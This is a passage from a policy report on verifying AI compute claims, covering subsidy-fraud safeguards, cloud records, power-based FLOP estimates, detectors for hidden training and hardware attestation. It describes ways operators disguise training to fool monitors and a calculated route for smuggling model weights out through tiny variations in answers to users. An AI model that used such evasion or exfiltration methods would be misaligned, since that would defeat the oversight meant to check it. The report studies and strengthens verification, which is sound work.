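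The city refunds rent rather than FLOP, so low utilisation doesn't in itself make the refund too large. It matters because the claimant has promised that it used all the rented chips for its own models, and a job that did almost no work on 72 chips may exist only to fill the list. To make such jobs visible, the commission could add a column for the number of passes and ask for utilisation as well as the use rate. A claimant that knew about the check would enter a more plausible token count. For the first sample job, anything from about 100 billion tokens (with all sub-networks active) to 410 billion (with two active) would imply a normal utilisation of 35 per cent. But the claimant would have to put the same number in its logs, and the dataset and finished model would have to be plausible for that number.

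### What each safeguard prevents

All of these programmes require the claimant to rent from an unaffiliated supplier. Without this rule, a company that owned idle chips could put them in a subsidiary, have the subsidiary bill it 10 million yuan, and collect up to 5 million in subsidies for moving money between its own accounts. Under Beijing's strict definition, neither company may hold any share in the other, directly or indirectly. They also may not share directors, supervisors or senior managers, have agreements to split revenue or risk, or have a chain of command between them.

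Officials can check shareholdings and directors in a company register, but private side agreements aren't recorded there. Two unrelated companies that both own chips could rent them to each other at the same price, so their payments cancel out, and each claim a refund. 深圳市科技创新局's *2026年度深圳市训力券形式审查要点*, Shenzhen's checklist for reviewers, blocks this particular trade by barring a company from being both an approved supplier and a voucher holder.

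A supplier can also inflate the invoice and secretly return the difference, as in the Hong Kong example earlier. If the city pays a share s of the invoice, the claimant gets its compute for free when the invoice is 1/s times the real price. Hong Kong paid three-quarters, so an invoice a third too high was enough. At 50 per cent the supplier has to double the price, and at Liaoning's 30 per cent it has to charge more than three times the real price. Beijing requires unit prices in line with the market, so a dishonest supplier and claimant would have to inflate the number of chips or days instead. Smaller inflation is still profitable, since every false yuan on the invoice adds s yuan to the subsidy, but low rates make it hard to profit much without an implausibly large invoice.

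Paying after delivery protects a city from companies that take the money and disappear. Beijing refunds compute only after the supplier has delivered it. In Shenzhen, the supplier accepts the voucher as part of its price and redeems it after finishing the work, so it bears the cost in the meantime. Paying afterwards also means that a fraudster needs either cash up front or a supplier willing to pretend it has been paid, but it is not evidence that the delivery was real.

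Beijing caps the total subsidy from national, city and district funds at half of a contract's approved cost, and Liaoning caps its provincial and local refunds together at 30 per cent. Without Beijing's cap, an institute could combine the city's 50 per cent subsidy with Yizhuang's 30 per cent and pay only a fifth of the bill. To enforce the cap, Beijing relies on claimants to list their other subsidies, including those they have applied for but not yet received. Beijing's cap does not mention money from other provinces, so a group with subsidiaries in two cities might claim twice for one project by splitting the contract between them.

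A company caught making a false claim must repay the money. Shanghai's declaration also makes the claimant accept legal responsibility for its documents, but repayment is the only specific consequence it lists. By the audit inequality, a company that expects nothing worse than repayment gains from lying unless detection is certain. Beijing gives the claimant six months to return the money after a notice and mentions no interest, so a false claim can work as an interest-free loan. But Beijing also warns that national penalties for misusing public funds apply and that fraud can lead to prosecution. Jiangxi and Shenzhen add bans on future funding, which hurt companies that depend on subsidies every year but have little effect on a branch opened for a single claim.

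Shenzhen also penalises accounting firms whose audit reports turn out to be false, by not using them for the city's own projects for a set time. This gives auditors a reason to report accurately even though the claimant pays them. The city also requires applicants to consent in advance to an audit of their compute use, and it commissions outside checks before it pays.

Yizhuang tightened its procedure during 2026. In March, under 北京经济技术开发区's *经开区2025年下半年“算力券”办事指南* (2026), its guide for the second half of 2025, experts reviewed the claims and the zone then decided on the payment. By August, the zone had added an outside auditor to examine the financial documents of every company it planned to support. Here too, the auditor does not examine the computing jobs.

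Several programmes publish the list of successful claimants and invite objections before paying. This could work better in Jiangxi than elsewhere, because the province has a fixed yearly budget and lowers the refund rate when approved claims exceed it. A false claim then reduces what honest claimants receive, which gives them a reason to object. But they rarely know what chips a rival has rented, so they are most likely to spot a company that does no AI work at all.

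### Reported problems

*害怕被落下就盲目跟风、需求不大也要上* (王, 朱 and 陆, 2026), an investigation for Liaowang, a magazine of the state news agency Xinhua, found that local officials worried more about waste than forgery. One official said that some companies open a branch in a city because of its subsidies, and that in the rush for investment it is hard to judge whether they will do anything for local industry. An official in another city complained that some AI companies collect subsidies and then collapse or vanish, leaving few assets to recover.

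Competition between cities makes this worse. The reporters describe a manufacturing city in the Yangtze delta that had little need for AI computing but copied its neighbours' vouchers anyway, and some went unclaimed. Another place built a large computing centre although local demand was less than a third of its capacity. A manager at a state-owned company said its centre, built partly to attract investors, earned enough to cover its running costs but not its equipment.

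Idle centres also weaken the checks. A supplier with empty racks can host a sham job for little more than the price of the electricity, and it earns the rental on paper. If the city owns the centre, the government that is supposed to question the claim also wants the centre to look busy and the vouchers to be handed out. Jiangxi's officials can ask the supplier to confirm that a transaction was real, which helps against a claimant acting alone but not against one colluding with a supplier that needs the customer.

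Vouchers for using other companies' models are easier to abuse. Shanghai refunds part of what a company pays to send requests to a model, and a company can send millions of pointless requests and still submit an accurate invoice and token count. The Huxiu commentary warns that companies may register in a city and inflate their token use with a platform's help, and says audits in several places have flagged this risk. It doesn't name any of those audits, so the warning is weak evidence.

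No audit or court seems to have publicly established a case of compute-voucher fraud by early December 2026. Shenzhen has one of the larger voucher programmes, but 深圳市审计局's *深圳市2025年度本级预算执行和其他财政收支审计工作报告* (2026), the city audit office's report on 2025 spending, presented in August, does not mention the vouchers. Auditors examined eight departments in depth, along with welfare funds, building projects and state companies, and referred 42 suspected offences involving 178 million yuan to other authorities. The omission is not evidence that voucher claims were either honest or dishonest. Local reports elsewhere may contain cases that drew no attention.

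Chinese auditors do publish findings of this kind of abuse when they look for it. Caixin's *Widespread Abuse Found in China's Consumer Goods Subsidies* (2025) reports that local audits uncovered widespread misuse of those subsidies, with millions of yuan in improper claims. Compute vouchers are newer, and the claims are more technical. Shenzhen issued its first vouchers only in March 2025, and the alleged Hong Kong fraud ran for years before anyone was charged.

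Shenzhen's auditors could check voucher claims against social insurance records, as they have already done with purchases for a national sports event. There they found supposedly competing bidders whose representatives had their insurance paid by the same company, and bids that were suspiciously alike. The same check on the staff of a voucher claimant and its supplier would test whether the two are really unaffiliated, without relying on a document that either of them wrote.

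## Checking a claim from cloud records and power readings

Shanghai's reviewers search the claimant's own log files with software the claimant supplies. The cloud provider also has records, because it has to bill customers correctly and keep its machines running. Every chip also draws electricity while it computes, which an outsider can in principle measure.

### What a cloud company already records

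*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews and privacy policies to describe what large and small cloud companies know about their customers.

| Type of data | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: names, addresses, payment details | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing: type and number of machines, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
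| Cluster: power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Only by changing the job, probably at a cost in speed |
| Single machine: how busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do | Only by changing the job, probably at a cost in speed |
| The job itself: code, training data, settings | No | Does not apply |

Billing records are the most useful cloud records for checking a compute claim. The customer can't edit them, and the provider has a reason to get them right, since it loses money on every hour it fails to bill. Providers also meter data flowing into and out of a cluster, which can indicate whether machines elsewhere took part in the same job.

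Providers design their services so that they can't inspect a customer's code or data. This protects trade secrets, but it also means a provider usually can't tell an auditor which model a job trained.

### How a provisioning audit would work

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an audit of the computing that a cloud company supplies to each customer. The audit is meant to support US export controls. The US government might one day let a foreign cloud company buy American chips only if it limits how much computing it sells to certain customers, and an auditor would then need to check that the company keeps to the limit.

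The provider links its allocation logs and billing records to each customer, along with any utilisation or power readings it has. It applies the hardware formula (chips × peak speed × time × utilisation) to each customer's jobs, adds up the results, and compares the sum with the accelerator-hours it billed. Twice a year it sends the totals and supporting records to the export control agency or to accredited auditors.

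The cloud provider does nearly all of this work itself. Its comparison with billed hours would expose a job that someone forgot to count, but not a customer the provider had left out of both sets of records. To find such a customer, an outside auditor would have to compare the billing records with something else, such as the customer's bank payments.

If the provider can't measure utilisation, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that it assume a default value or infer one from power use. A default can be badly wrong for a particular customer. With a default of 35 per cent, a job that ran at 60 per cent would appear 42 per cent smaller than it was, and one that ran at 20 per cent would appear 75 per cent larger. A subsidy paid per FLOP on this basis would favour the customers with the lowest utilisation.

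Avellar and Grunewald rate the audit's effectiveness as medium, meaning that a sophisticated company could get around it. The rating is their judgement, because nobody runs such audits for export control yet. They would limit the audit to large customers in high-risk countries because it is fairly intrusive, and they expect that providers will need a way to pool data about customers who use more than one.

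### Why the result is only a ceiling

A cloud company's records show the most computing a customer could have used, which Heim, Fist and colleagues call the customer's compute budget. The provider can calculate it from the chips and hours it rented out, or more precisely from measurements of how heavily the customer used the chips. Even the measured total is an upper limit on the computing behind any single model, because the customer may have used part of it for experiments, serving users or other models.

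An upper limit on compute can still show that a small developer stayed below a regulatory threshold. A company that rented 2,000 H100s for 90 days and ran them at 60 per cent of peak could have performed about 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so those chips alone can't have taken a model past the EU's threshold of 10^25. If it had rented 10,000 chips, the limit would be 4.6 × 10^25, and the company might or might not have trained a model past the threshold.

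Providers could begin with the few customers who rent enough chips to reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but they would need to set the cut-off carefully. Heim, Fist and colleagues calculate that reaching 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would take about 60,000 H100s at 34 per cent utilisation. If the chips ran at 34 per cent of their 16-bit peak speed, about 38,000 would be enough. A provider that checked only customers with at least 60,000 chips could therefore miss a run well above the threshold.

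A ceiling on the compute that chips could have performed is much better at catching exaggeration than concealment. A voucher claimant who reports 10^24 FLOP on chips that could have performed only half as many has overstated its use. But an under-reported figure never exceeds the ceiling, so this check can't catch the under-reporting that thresholds and efficiency rewards encourage.

Provider records make concealment harder. The developer in the earlier example trained on 10,000 H100s and declared 4,500. The provider's invoices would list all 10,000, so the developer would have to explain what the other 5,500 were doing. It might say they were used to answer users' questions. To test that, an auditor needs evidence of what kind of work the chips did.

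### When the developer and the provider are the same company

These checks assume that the cloud provider has no stake in the claim. Erben and colleagues point out that the provider's data are weaker evidence when it is closely integrated with the developer or belongs to the same firm. This is common among the largest developers. Google sells cloud computing and trains its own models. Meta announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. If Meta trains a model on its own chips, no independent company issues an invoice, and any allocation record an auditor receives comes from Meta.

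A separate company can have a similar conflict of interest if it owns shares in the developer or depends on it for much of its revenue. If Beijing's voucher rule against shared ownership were applied to frontier models, it would exclude every developer that trains in its own data centres.

The EU faces another obstacle because about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues. The Commission would need foreign governments to cooperate or would have to enforce EU law abroad. They suggest a voluntary alternative, in which developers ask their cloud companies for the records and submit them as proof. This is a weak check on a compute threshold, because a developer with something to hide won't ask. It works much better for a subsidy, because the authority can refuse to pay until the provider has sent the records, wherever the provider is.

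### Estimating computation from power

Every operation uses some energy, so the energy a set of chips consumed limits how much work they can have done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) use this limit in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* to study how much computation an operator could hide from a power meter. The limit becomes much tighter if the inspector can rerun the operator's declared jobs and measure how much power they need.

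Energy use is hard to convert into FLOP because chips also use energy to move data and, as Heim, Fist and colleagues note, power does not rise in proportion to performance. An inspector therefore has to calibrate the conversion on jobs whose FLOP count is known.

A 2026 experiment did this on two Nvidia V100s, accelerators that developers once used for frontier models. The researcher trained small language models on random tokens and recorded three signals: the power each chip drew, how much of the time its memory was active, and how much data passed between the two chips. A software tool counted the true FLOP from the sizes of the matrices that the chips multiplied. The estimate came from a formula of this kind:

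FLOP = (E − a × M − b × N − P × t) / e

E is the energy the chips used above their idle level, M is the data moved to and from memory, N is the data sent between the chips, and t is the duration of the job. The constants are a and b, the energy needed to move a terabyte of data by each route; P, a fixed overhead in watts; and e, the energy per operation. Subtracting the other uses of energy from E should leave only the energy spent on calculation.

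The researcher tried 91 combinations of model size, passage length and other settings, and used the 88 that kept the chips busy at least 80 per cent of the time. Each ran ten times. The researcher then calibrated the formula's constants on a random two-thirds of the combinations and tested it on the remaining third, repeating this 200 times. The median errors on the test combinations were as follows.

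| Estimator | Median error |
|---|---|
| Formula with power, memory and chip-to-chip traffic | 15.1% |
| Formula with power and memory | 15.1% |
| Formula with power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network using all three signals | 10.4% |

The formula did better without the memory and traffic readings. This helps an inspector, because a power meter is easier to install than a device that reads the traffic between chips. But an inspector may still need the memory and traffic readings, because the most accurate estimator, the neural network, was given them as well as power.

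A median error of 10.4 per cent is small compared with the threefold range that remains when an outsider doesn't know the utilisation, and it falls within the Commission's 30 per cent margin. But the error was larger for half of the settings. A large training run uses much the same settings on every chip for weeks, so if the estimator underestimates by 15 per cent for those settings, it will do so on all the chips and the error will not average out.

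The researcher also ran jobs designed to mislead the estimator. The most effective deception raised the median error to about 25 per cent, and in the worst case the estimator missed 41 per cent of the computation. With an error that large, a run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would be estimated at 8.9 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold. The neural network was the most accurate estimator on honest jobs but also the easiest to mislead. One person designed both the estimator and the deceptions in limited time, and a company with millions of dollars at stake could put far more effort into deception.

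A power-based estimate, like the hardware-based one, can't separate the compute a rule counts from the compute it excludes, so it has to be combined with evidence of what the work was for.

### Telling training from other work

Training includes a backward pass and parameter updates, which inference doesn't need. These steps change how a chip draws power and uses its memory, so software can learn to recognise training without seeing the model or its data.

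Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to data-centre accelerators. When operators were honest, the classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It also worked on a GPU model absent from its training data, provided the data covered the other eight.

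The classifier did less well when operators disguised their training. It recognised an average of 95.2 per cent of training disguised in ways that were new to it, excluding attacks by someone who had studied the classifier. It caught between 43 and 87 per cent of those attacks.

Even a small error rate produces many false alarms in a large data centre. The classifier wrongly labelled about 3 per cent of the readings from other work as training. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips that only served users would produce about 3,000 false alarms in every round of readings. Heim, Fist and colleagues had already warned that an error rate of 5 per cent might be too high when the result is a report to a regulator. An inspector would need to look for patterns across many chips and many hours before accusing anyone.

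Reinforcement learning causes a different problem, because generating attempts is the same operation as answering a user. A classifier could correctly label this work as inference even though it belongs in the model's training total. A developer that generates attempts on separate machines could then cite that label to leave the work out of its reported total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to separate as the two converge.

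### Who controls the readings

The readings that Rahman and Tajdari used come from software on the machine. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026), current GPUs have no trustworthy record of their own use. Even the H100 has no sealed log, and someone who controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress its counters. An operator could also play back readings from a permitted job while running a different one. A better classifier would not help, because it would be analysing the wrong job.

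How far an inspector can trust chip readings depends on who owns the chips. A cloud customer normally controls only its own software, so the provider can read the chips from outside the customer's reach. When the developer owns the chips, the same readings are just a more detailed form of self-reporting. The V100 experiment tested the arithmetic of the estimate, but not whether an inspector could trust the readings. The researcher read the power figures from sensors on the chips through Nvidia's software, and the experiment ruled out deceptions that tampered with them.

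Rahman and Tajdari say their result holds only if the counters are trustworthy. They say a real system would need a way to read the counters that the operator can't alter, data signed with a key inside the chip (discussed in the next section), and a check that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. Monfared and colleagues try to do without trusted hardware. In their method, an inspector sends the chip a calculation whose answer is easy to check and times the reply, since a chip that is busy with something else should answer late. They present this as evidence of activity rather than proof, and the test uses some of the computing it is meant to measure.

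An inspector could also measure power with their own meter. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 open models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it hadn't seen. They then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. The classifier detected three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time, even though each was new to it. It detected the fourth only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, but an extra rule raised this to at least 98 per cent.

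The slowdown itself deters deception because it raises c, the cost of the deception in the earlier calculation of when lying is profitable. A company that must rent up to three times as many chip-hours to hide a run would often be better off paying for the duties it was trying to avoid.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current that an H200 drew during permitted work and had a monitor flag anything that looked different, rather than teaching a classifier to recognize training. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. This method would directly test the developer's claim that the 5,500 chips were serving users.

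The method depends on an honest initial recording. If the operator trains a model while the inspector is recording the permitted work, the monitor may treat training as normal and never flag it. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recording, repeat it on different days, and later test the monitor with jobs it should flag. An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be training, a scientific simulation or an honest mistake.

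### From two chips to 100,000

These experiments were all far smaller than the training runs that the laws cover. The V100 researcher used two old chips with 16 gigabytes of memory each and trained on random tokens in a single number format. Kimpson used one H200 and a model with 168 million parameters, against 405 billion for Llama 3.1. Gargiulo and Kulp also used one H200. Rahman and Tajdari used up to eight chips in one machine. A frontier run involves tens of thousands of chips exchanging data over a network, with frequent failures and restarts, and other jobs may be running in the same building.

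The power-based method may be less accurate on larger systems. In the same researcher's earlier test on a small single-board computer, its average error was 4.5 per cent. On the two V100s, the simple formula's median error was about three times as large. The two tests differed in too many ways to establish a trend, but they give no reason to expect a smaller error in a large cluster.

Monitoring every chip would also produce too many false alarms. If 100,000 chips each had a probe and Kimpson's rate of one false alarm every 8.8 hours held, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour. They could instead put probes on a random sample of chips or measure the whole building's power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, modelled a meter for a whole facility. In the model, the meter could detect training in which the chips work in step, and hiding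 such training from it was expensive. Detection was harder than at a single chip, however, and they tested the method on simulated power data.

A convincing test would need thousands of current chips, linked as in a real cluster. They would do a real training run of a week or more, with a FLOP count that the testers knew but the estimators did not. The test would include different number formats and mixture-of-experts models, with ordinary inference running alongside. The inspectors would use their own meters, and a separate team with its own budget would try to fool them. The testers would also have to set the acceptable error in advance.

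Frontier companies have the chips for this but little reason to share the true figures. Publicly funded projects are better placed. Switzerland's Alps cluster, for example, has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips and trained Apertus, an open model with published training data. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take about a week on 5,000 H100s at 35 per cent utilisation. It would cost about $700,000 at the optimistic rental price that Heim and Koessler used, which is modest by the standards of the field. Beijing can give a single research institute six times that amount in compute subsidies.

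## Proving that no compute was left out

A developer can support a claim of high compute use with records of the work, but to support a claim of low use, it has to show that it did no other work. Records of one job don't show whether there were others. In the earlier example, the developer used 10,000 chips and declared 4,500, and every log from those 4,500 could have been genuine.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into three checks: that the declared jobs ran as described, that the known chips did nothing else, and that the operator has no other chips. The first check is enough to confirm a claim of high use. A claim of low use needs all three, and an operator with a run to hide will target the weakest. The operator could also split the undeclared computation between known chips and a secret site, so Baker and colleagues suggest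 setting a stricter limit for each check than for the total.

### Accounting for a 10,000-chip cluster

Compute accounting adds up the verified uses of a set of chips to show that too little capacity is left over for an undeclared job. Baker and colleagues designed their version for treaties between rival states, but the same arithmetic applies when a regulator checks a company.

The inspector first establishes the capacity by counting the chips, checking their type and installing electricity meters that record when they are running. Ten thousand H100s supply 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the meters show that chips were switched off for 1.4 million of those hours, they were switched on for the other 20.2 million.

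The operator then declares every job that ran in that time, along with the code, the data and the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). An operator with a run to hide will exaggerate how much compute its other jobs used, so that they seem to fill the time. To rule out a hidden run, the inspector therefore has to check that the declared jobs used as much compute as the operator claims.

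The inspector checks the declared work by re-running a sample of it. For training, they pick random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeat the training between them on trusted chips, and see whether the results match. For a chatbot, they re-run random prompts. If 3 per cent of the declared chip-hours are fictitious and the inspector samples in proportion to chip-hours, 100 samples have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one fake. At 500 chip-hours each, the samples would take 0.25 per cent of the cluster's time.

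This calculation assumes that a re-run exposes every fake, which nobody has established. An operator could submit "training" code that just copies finished parameters from the data file, or join the records of two different runs. Many of these tricks fail if the starting parameters and the order of the data are random, and the inspector can verify both. But an operator can't shuffle the data in advance when the model generates it during reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues also note that researchers have tested the defences only in limited experiments.

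Next, the inspector converts the declared FLOP into chip-hours:

chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation)

The inspector has to assume the highest utilisation the job could plausibly have reached. Otherwise an operator could finish a job quickly, report that it ran slowly, and use the spare time for something else.

| Declared job | FLOP (10^24) | Chip-hours it took (millions) | Actual utilisation | Highest plausible utilisation | Chip-hours accounted for (millions) |
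|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the declared model | 9.0 | 7.2 | 35% | 50% | 5.1 |
| Answering users | 3.6 | 10.0 | 10% | 15% | 6.7 |
| Experiments | 3.2 | 3.0 | 30% | 50% | 1.8 |
| Total | 15.8 | 20.2 | | | 13.6 |

The inspector can't account for 6.6 million chip-hours, although the operator hid nothing. At 50 per cent utilisation, those chip-hours are enough for a training run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold.

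A separate hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would need 5.6 million chip-hours, or 28 per cent of the cluster's running time. But this operator has declared a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so another 10^24 of hidden training would bring that model to the threshold. To rule this out, the inspector must get the unexplained share of running time below 2.8 per cent. If the operator had declared 3 × 10^24, it could leave 19 per cent unexplained. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, both limits would be a tenth as large.

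Reaching 2.8 per cent requires estimating the best possible utilisation of each job to within about 3 per cent. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation varies from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent depending on the job, hardware and programming. Timing a re-run doesn't show the best possible utilisation, because an operator could submit a slow version of its code after running a faster one. Baker and colleagues suggest using computer models of how fast each job can run, and sensors to detect changes in how the chips work. For now, this kind of accounting could probably rule out a very large hidden run on a small cluster, but not a modest addition to a model near the threshold.

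### Work that the chips did twice

An inspector could count operations instead of hours, by estimating from power readings how many FLOP the chips carried out and subtracting the declared total. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that recomputation, which saves memory by repeating calculations, can also leave a difference. An operator might declare a training run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips actually did 1.5 × 10^25 because of recomputation. To the inspector, the undeclared 5 × 10^24 FLOP could be either recomputation or a hidden job half the size of the declared run.

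Repeating the whole forward pass once adds a third to the model's training compute, so it would explain 3.3 × 10^24 operations of the gap and leave 1.7 × 10^24 unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest that the rules cap the ratio of operations the chips perform to operations the model needs. The strictest cap would ban recomputation, which would slow training substantially. The Commission excludes repeated calculations from a model's total, but an inspector still has to tell them apart from undeclared work.

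Scher and Thiergart favour avoiding some of this measurement by dividing an operator's chips into small groups, for example of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group can still answer users, since sending text takes little bandwidth, but it can't easily join a large training run, in which chips constantly exchange parameter updates. Moving the user-serving chips in the example into such groups would halve the unexplained remainder. However, the groups could still generate synthetic data or attempts for reinforcement learning, which may count toward a model's total. Better methods of training over slow connections would also weaken the barrier.

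### Evidence that the operator can't rewrite

The operator writes the declarations, so an inspector needs evidence from another source, possibly the chip itself. A chip with a feature called secure boot starts only with approved system software, and that software could sign a certificate for each job using a secret key stored in the chip. The operator could not forge the signature by editing a file. The operator could still withhold a job's certificate, so Baker and colleagues propose that the chip count its certificates with a counter that nobody can reset.

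Current chips may not be secure enough. In 2020, researchers broke a certified Intel security module using a laptop, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler processor that monitors what goes in and out. Opening the enclosure would erase the secret keys and could also disable the chip. These processors could combine their records to certify that training a model took less than a given number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure. They could also certify that nobody had ever trained a model above the threshold on those chips,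 which is the statement a regulator needs. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security. Estimates for building such hardware, gathered for the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, range from tens of millions of dollars and two years to "total impossibility", at least for hardware that rival states would trust.

Inspectors can add the external sensors described earlier to existing equipment, but these sensors check only the total, not the declarations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* has to assume that the declared job really ran, because a power meter can't confirm it. Precise accounting might also need a sensor for every chip, which Baker and colleagues say would mean making and installing millions of sensors.

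*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre. A device on each external cable would compute a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if any of the data changes. The inspector would receive only the hashes, while the operator kept the data. The inspector could later pick any hash and require the operator to repeat the job behind it in a secure facility. If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one, however large the site.

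By a deliberately high estimate, storing a year of traffic for a site with 100,000 chips would cost about €22.5 million, under 1 per cent of the cost of the site. If each word were hashed separately, an inspector could work out the text by trying every word in the model's vocabulary. Hashing longer stretches of traffic together prevents this.

The device, which nobody has built yet, would make the results of a hidden job harder to take out of the building, but it wouldn't detect the job. Results could also leak out disguised as tiny variations in the answers to users. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that an operator could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a site with 200,000 chips this way in under three days. At the same rate per chip, it would take about 46 days from a 10,000-chip cluster. Making the answers to users exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage.

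Cryptography offers more exact evidence about the declared work. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that someone did a calculation correctly, without revealing the inputs. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), producing a proof took about 17 seconds for each step of training a small add-on to a model, and checking it took less than a hundredth of a second. At that rate, ten thousand steps would take about 47 hours to prove. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids proving each step by certifying only the result of training, and handles models about a hundred times larger than earlier systems could. But its proof takes the same amount of work to produce however many steps the training took, so it doesn't show how much compute the developer used. Neither method detects a job if the operator never offers a proof of it.

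The estimates of readiness below come mostly from Scher and Thiergart and date from November 2024.

| Evidence | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Register of all jobs | Under 1 year | The operator writes it |
| Re-running samples | 1–5 years | Needs a data centre both sides trust, itself 1–6 years away |
| Chips that log the model in their memory | 1–5 years | Security of existing chips |
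| Sealed enclosure with a second processor | 2–5 years | Needs mass production of new hardware |
| Sensors outside the chip | 1–2 years | Can't confirm what the chips computed |
| Traffic recording | A few months for a demonstration device, according to Cankaya and colleagues | Misses work whose results stay inside |

These are guesses about engineering that had barely begun. Some of the delay comes from the need for secrecy. The register would contain the developer's code, data and model, so a re-run has to take place somewhere that reveals little more than whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could do much of this work within one to two years if they were allowed to read the code instead of relying on technology to keep it secret. Two rival states may refuse this, but a company already has to give its regulator confidential documents and needs to trust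 only that the regulator will protect them.

### Chips that nobody declared

Even a complete account of one cluster does not show whether there is a second cluster elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart recommend looking for chips rather than buildings, because developers are getting better at training across several sites and buildings can be disguised. According to the UN board, a single company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. A register could track each chip from the factory through every sale until its owner scraps it, and inspectors could visit a random sample to check that the chips are at their registered locations. The millions of chips already sold would be harder to register because someone would have to trace them.

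Satellites can spot large construction projects and power lines, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, or always from factories. Underground or underwater sites are even harder to find. Grid operators know about the substations that large AI data centres often have, but other large users of electricity have them too. Ten thousand H100s can draw 7 megawatts, and dividing them among ten ordinary data centres would add only 0.7 megawatts to each. Satellite and grid data are therefore more useful for choosing sites to inspect than for showing that no undeclared site exists.

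A company that wants to hide compute can rent chips in another country instead of building a secret site. The rental leaves invoices and bank payments, which a financial audit might find. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million, which would stand out in a start-up's accounts but not in those of a company that spends billions on computing.

### What a subsidy office can leave out

A regulator enforcing a threshold has to look for unreported models, but a subsidy office deals only with applicants and can refuse to pay them. The office therefore doesn't need satellite images, a national chip register or hardware that can withstand a foreign intelligence service.

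For a voucher, the office only has to confirm that the declared jobs ran on the chips in the invoice. It can re-run samples and ignore whatever else the applicant did, although it should check that nobody has claimed for the same job twice. Baker and colleagues reach the same conclusion for any rule that only requires someone to have done a certain job.

When a developer is paid for using little compute, the claim is harder to verify, but the office can set conditions before the run starts. It can require the applicant to train on a named cluster rented from an unaffiliated supplier, with meters already in place. If too many chip-hours remain unexplained, the office can refuse the claim without proving that anyone lied. An honest applicant may lose money this way, so the office should publish the limit on unexplained chip-hours in advance.

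The office also has to stop an applicant from doing most of the training elsewhere and declaring only the end of it. It can do this by choosing the random number that sets the model's starting parameters and requiring checkpoints from then on. If the re-runs match, the applicant can't easily have brought in parameters from another cluster, so the office can check the model's history without accounting for every chip the company owns. This doesn't cover synthetic data generated elsewhere, or trial runs on other machines that engineers used to choose settings. If the rule counts that work, the office has to rely on the applicant's accounts, cloud bills and staff.

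## Measuring the electricity a training run used

A utility bills a data centre for every kilowatt-hour it delivers, so a site's total electricity use is well documented. A single training run's share of that total is much harder to establish, because the run may use only some of the machines for part of the year, and all the machines share one cooling system.

### From the site meter to the chip

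The utility's meter is accurate enough for billing. The utility and the customer also check each other, since the utility loses money if the reading is too low and the customer loses money if it is too high. The meter does not record electricity that the site generates itself, for example with back-up generators or solar panels.

Inside the site, some of the electricity goes to cooling, lighting and losses in electrical equipment. The rest reaches the computers, usually through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a battery system that keeps them running during a power cut. Engineers describe the split with a ratio called power usage effectiveness:

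PUE = total energy used by the site / energy used by the computing equipment

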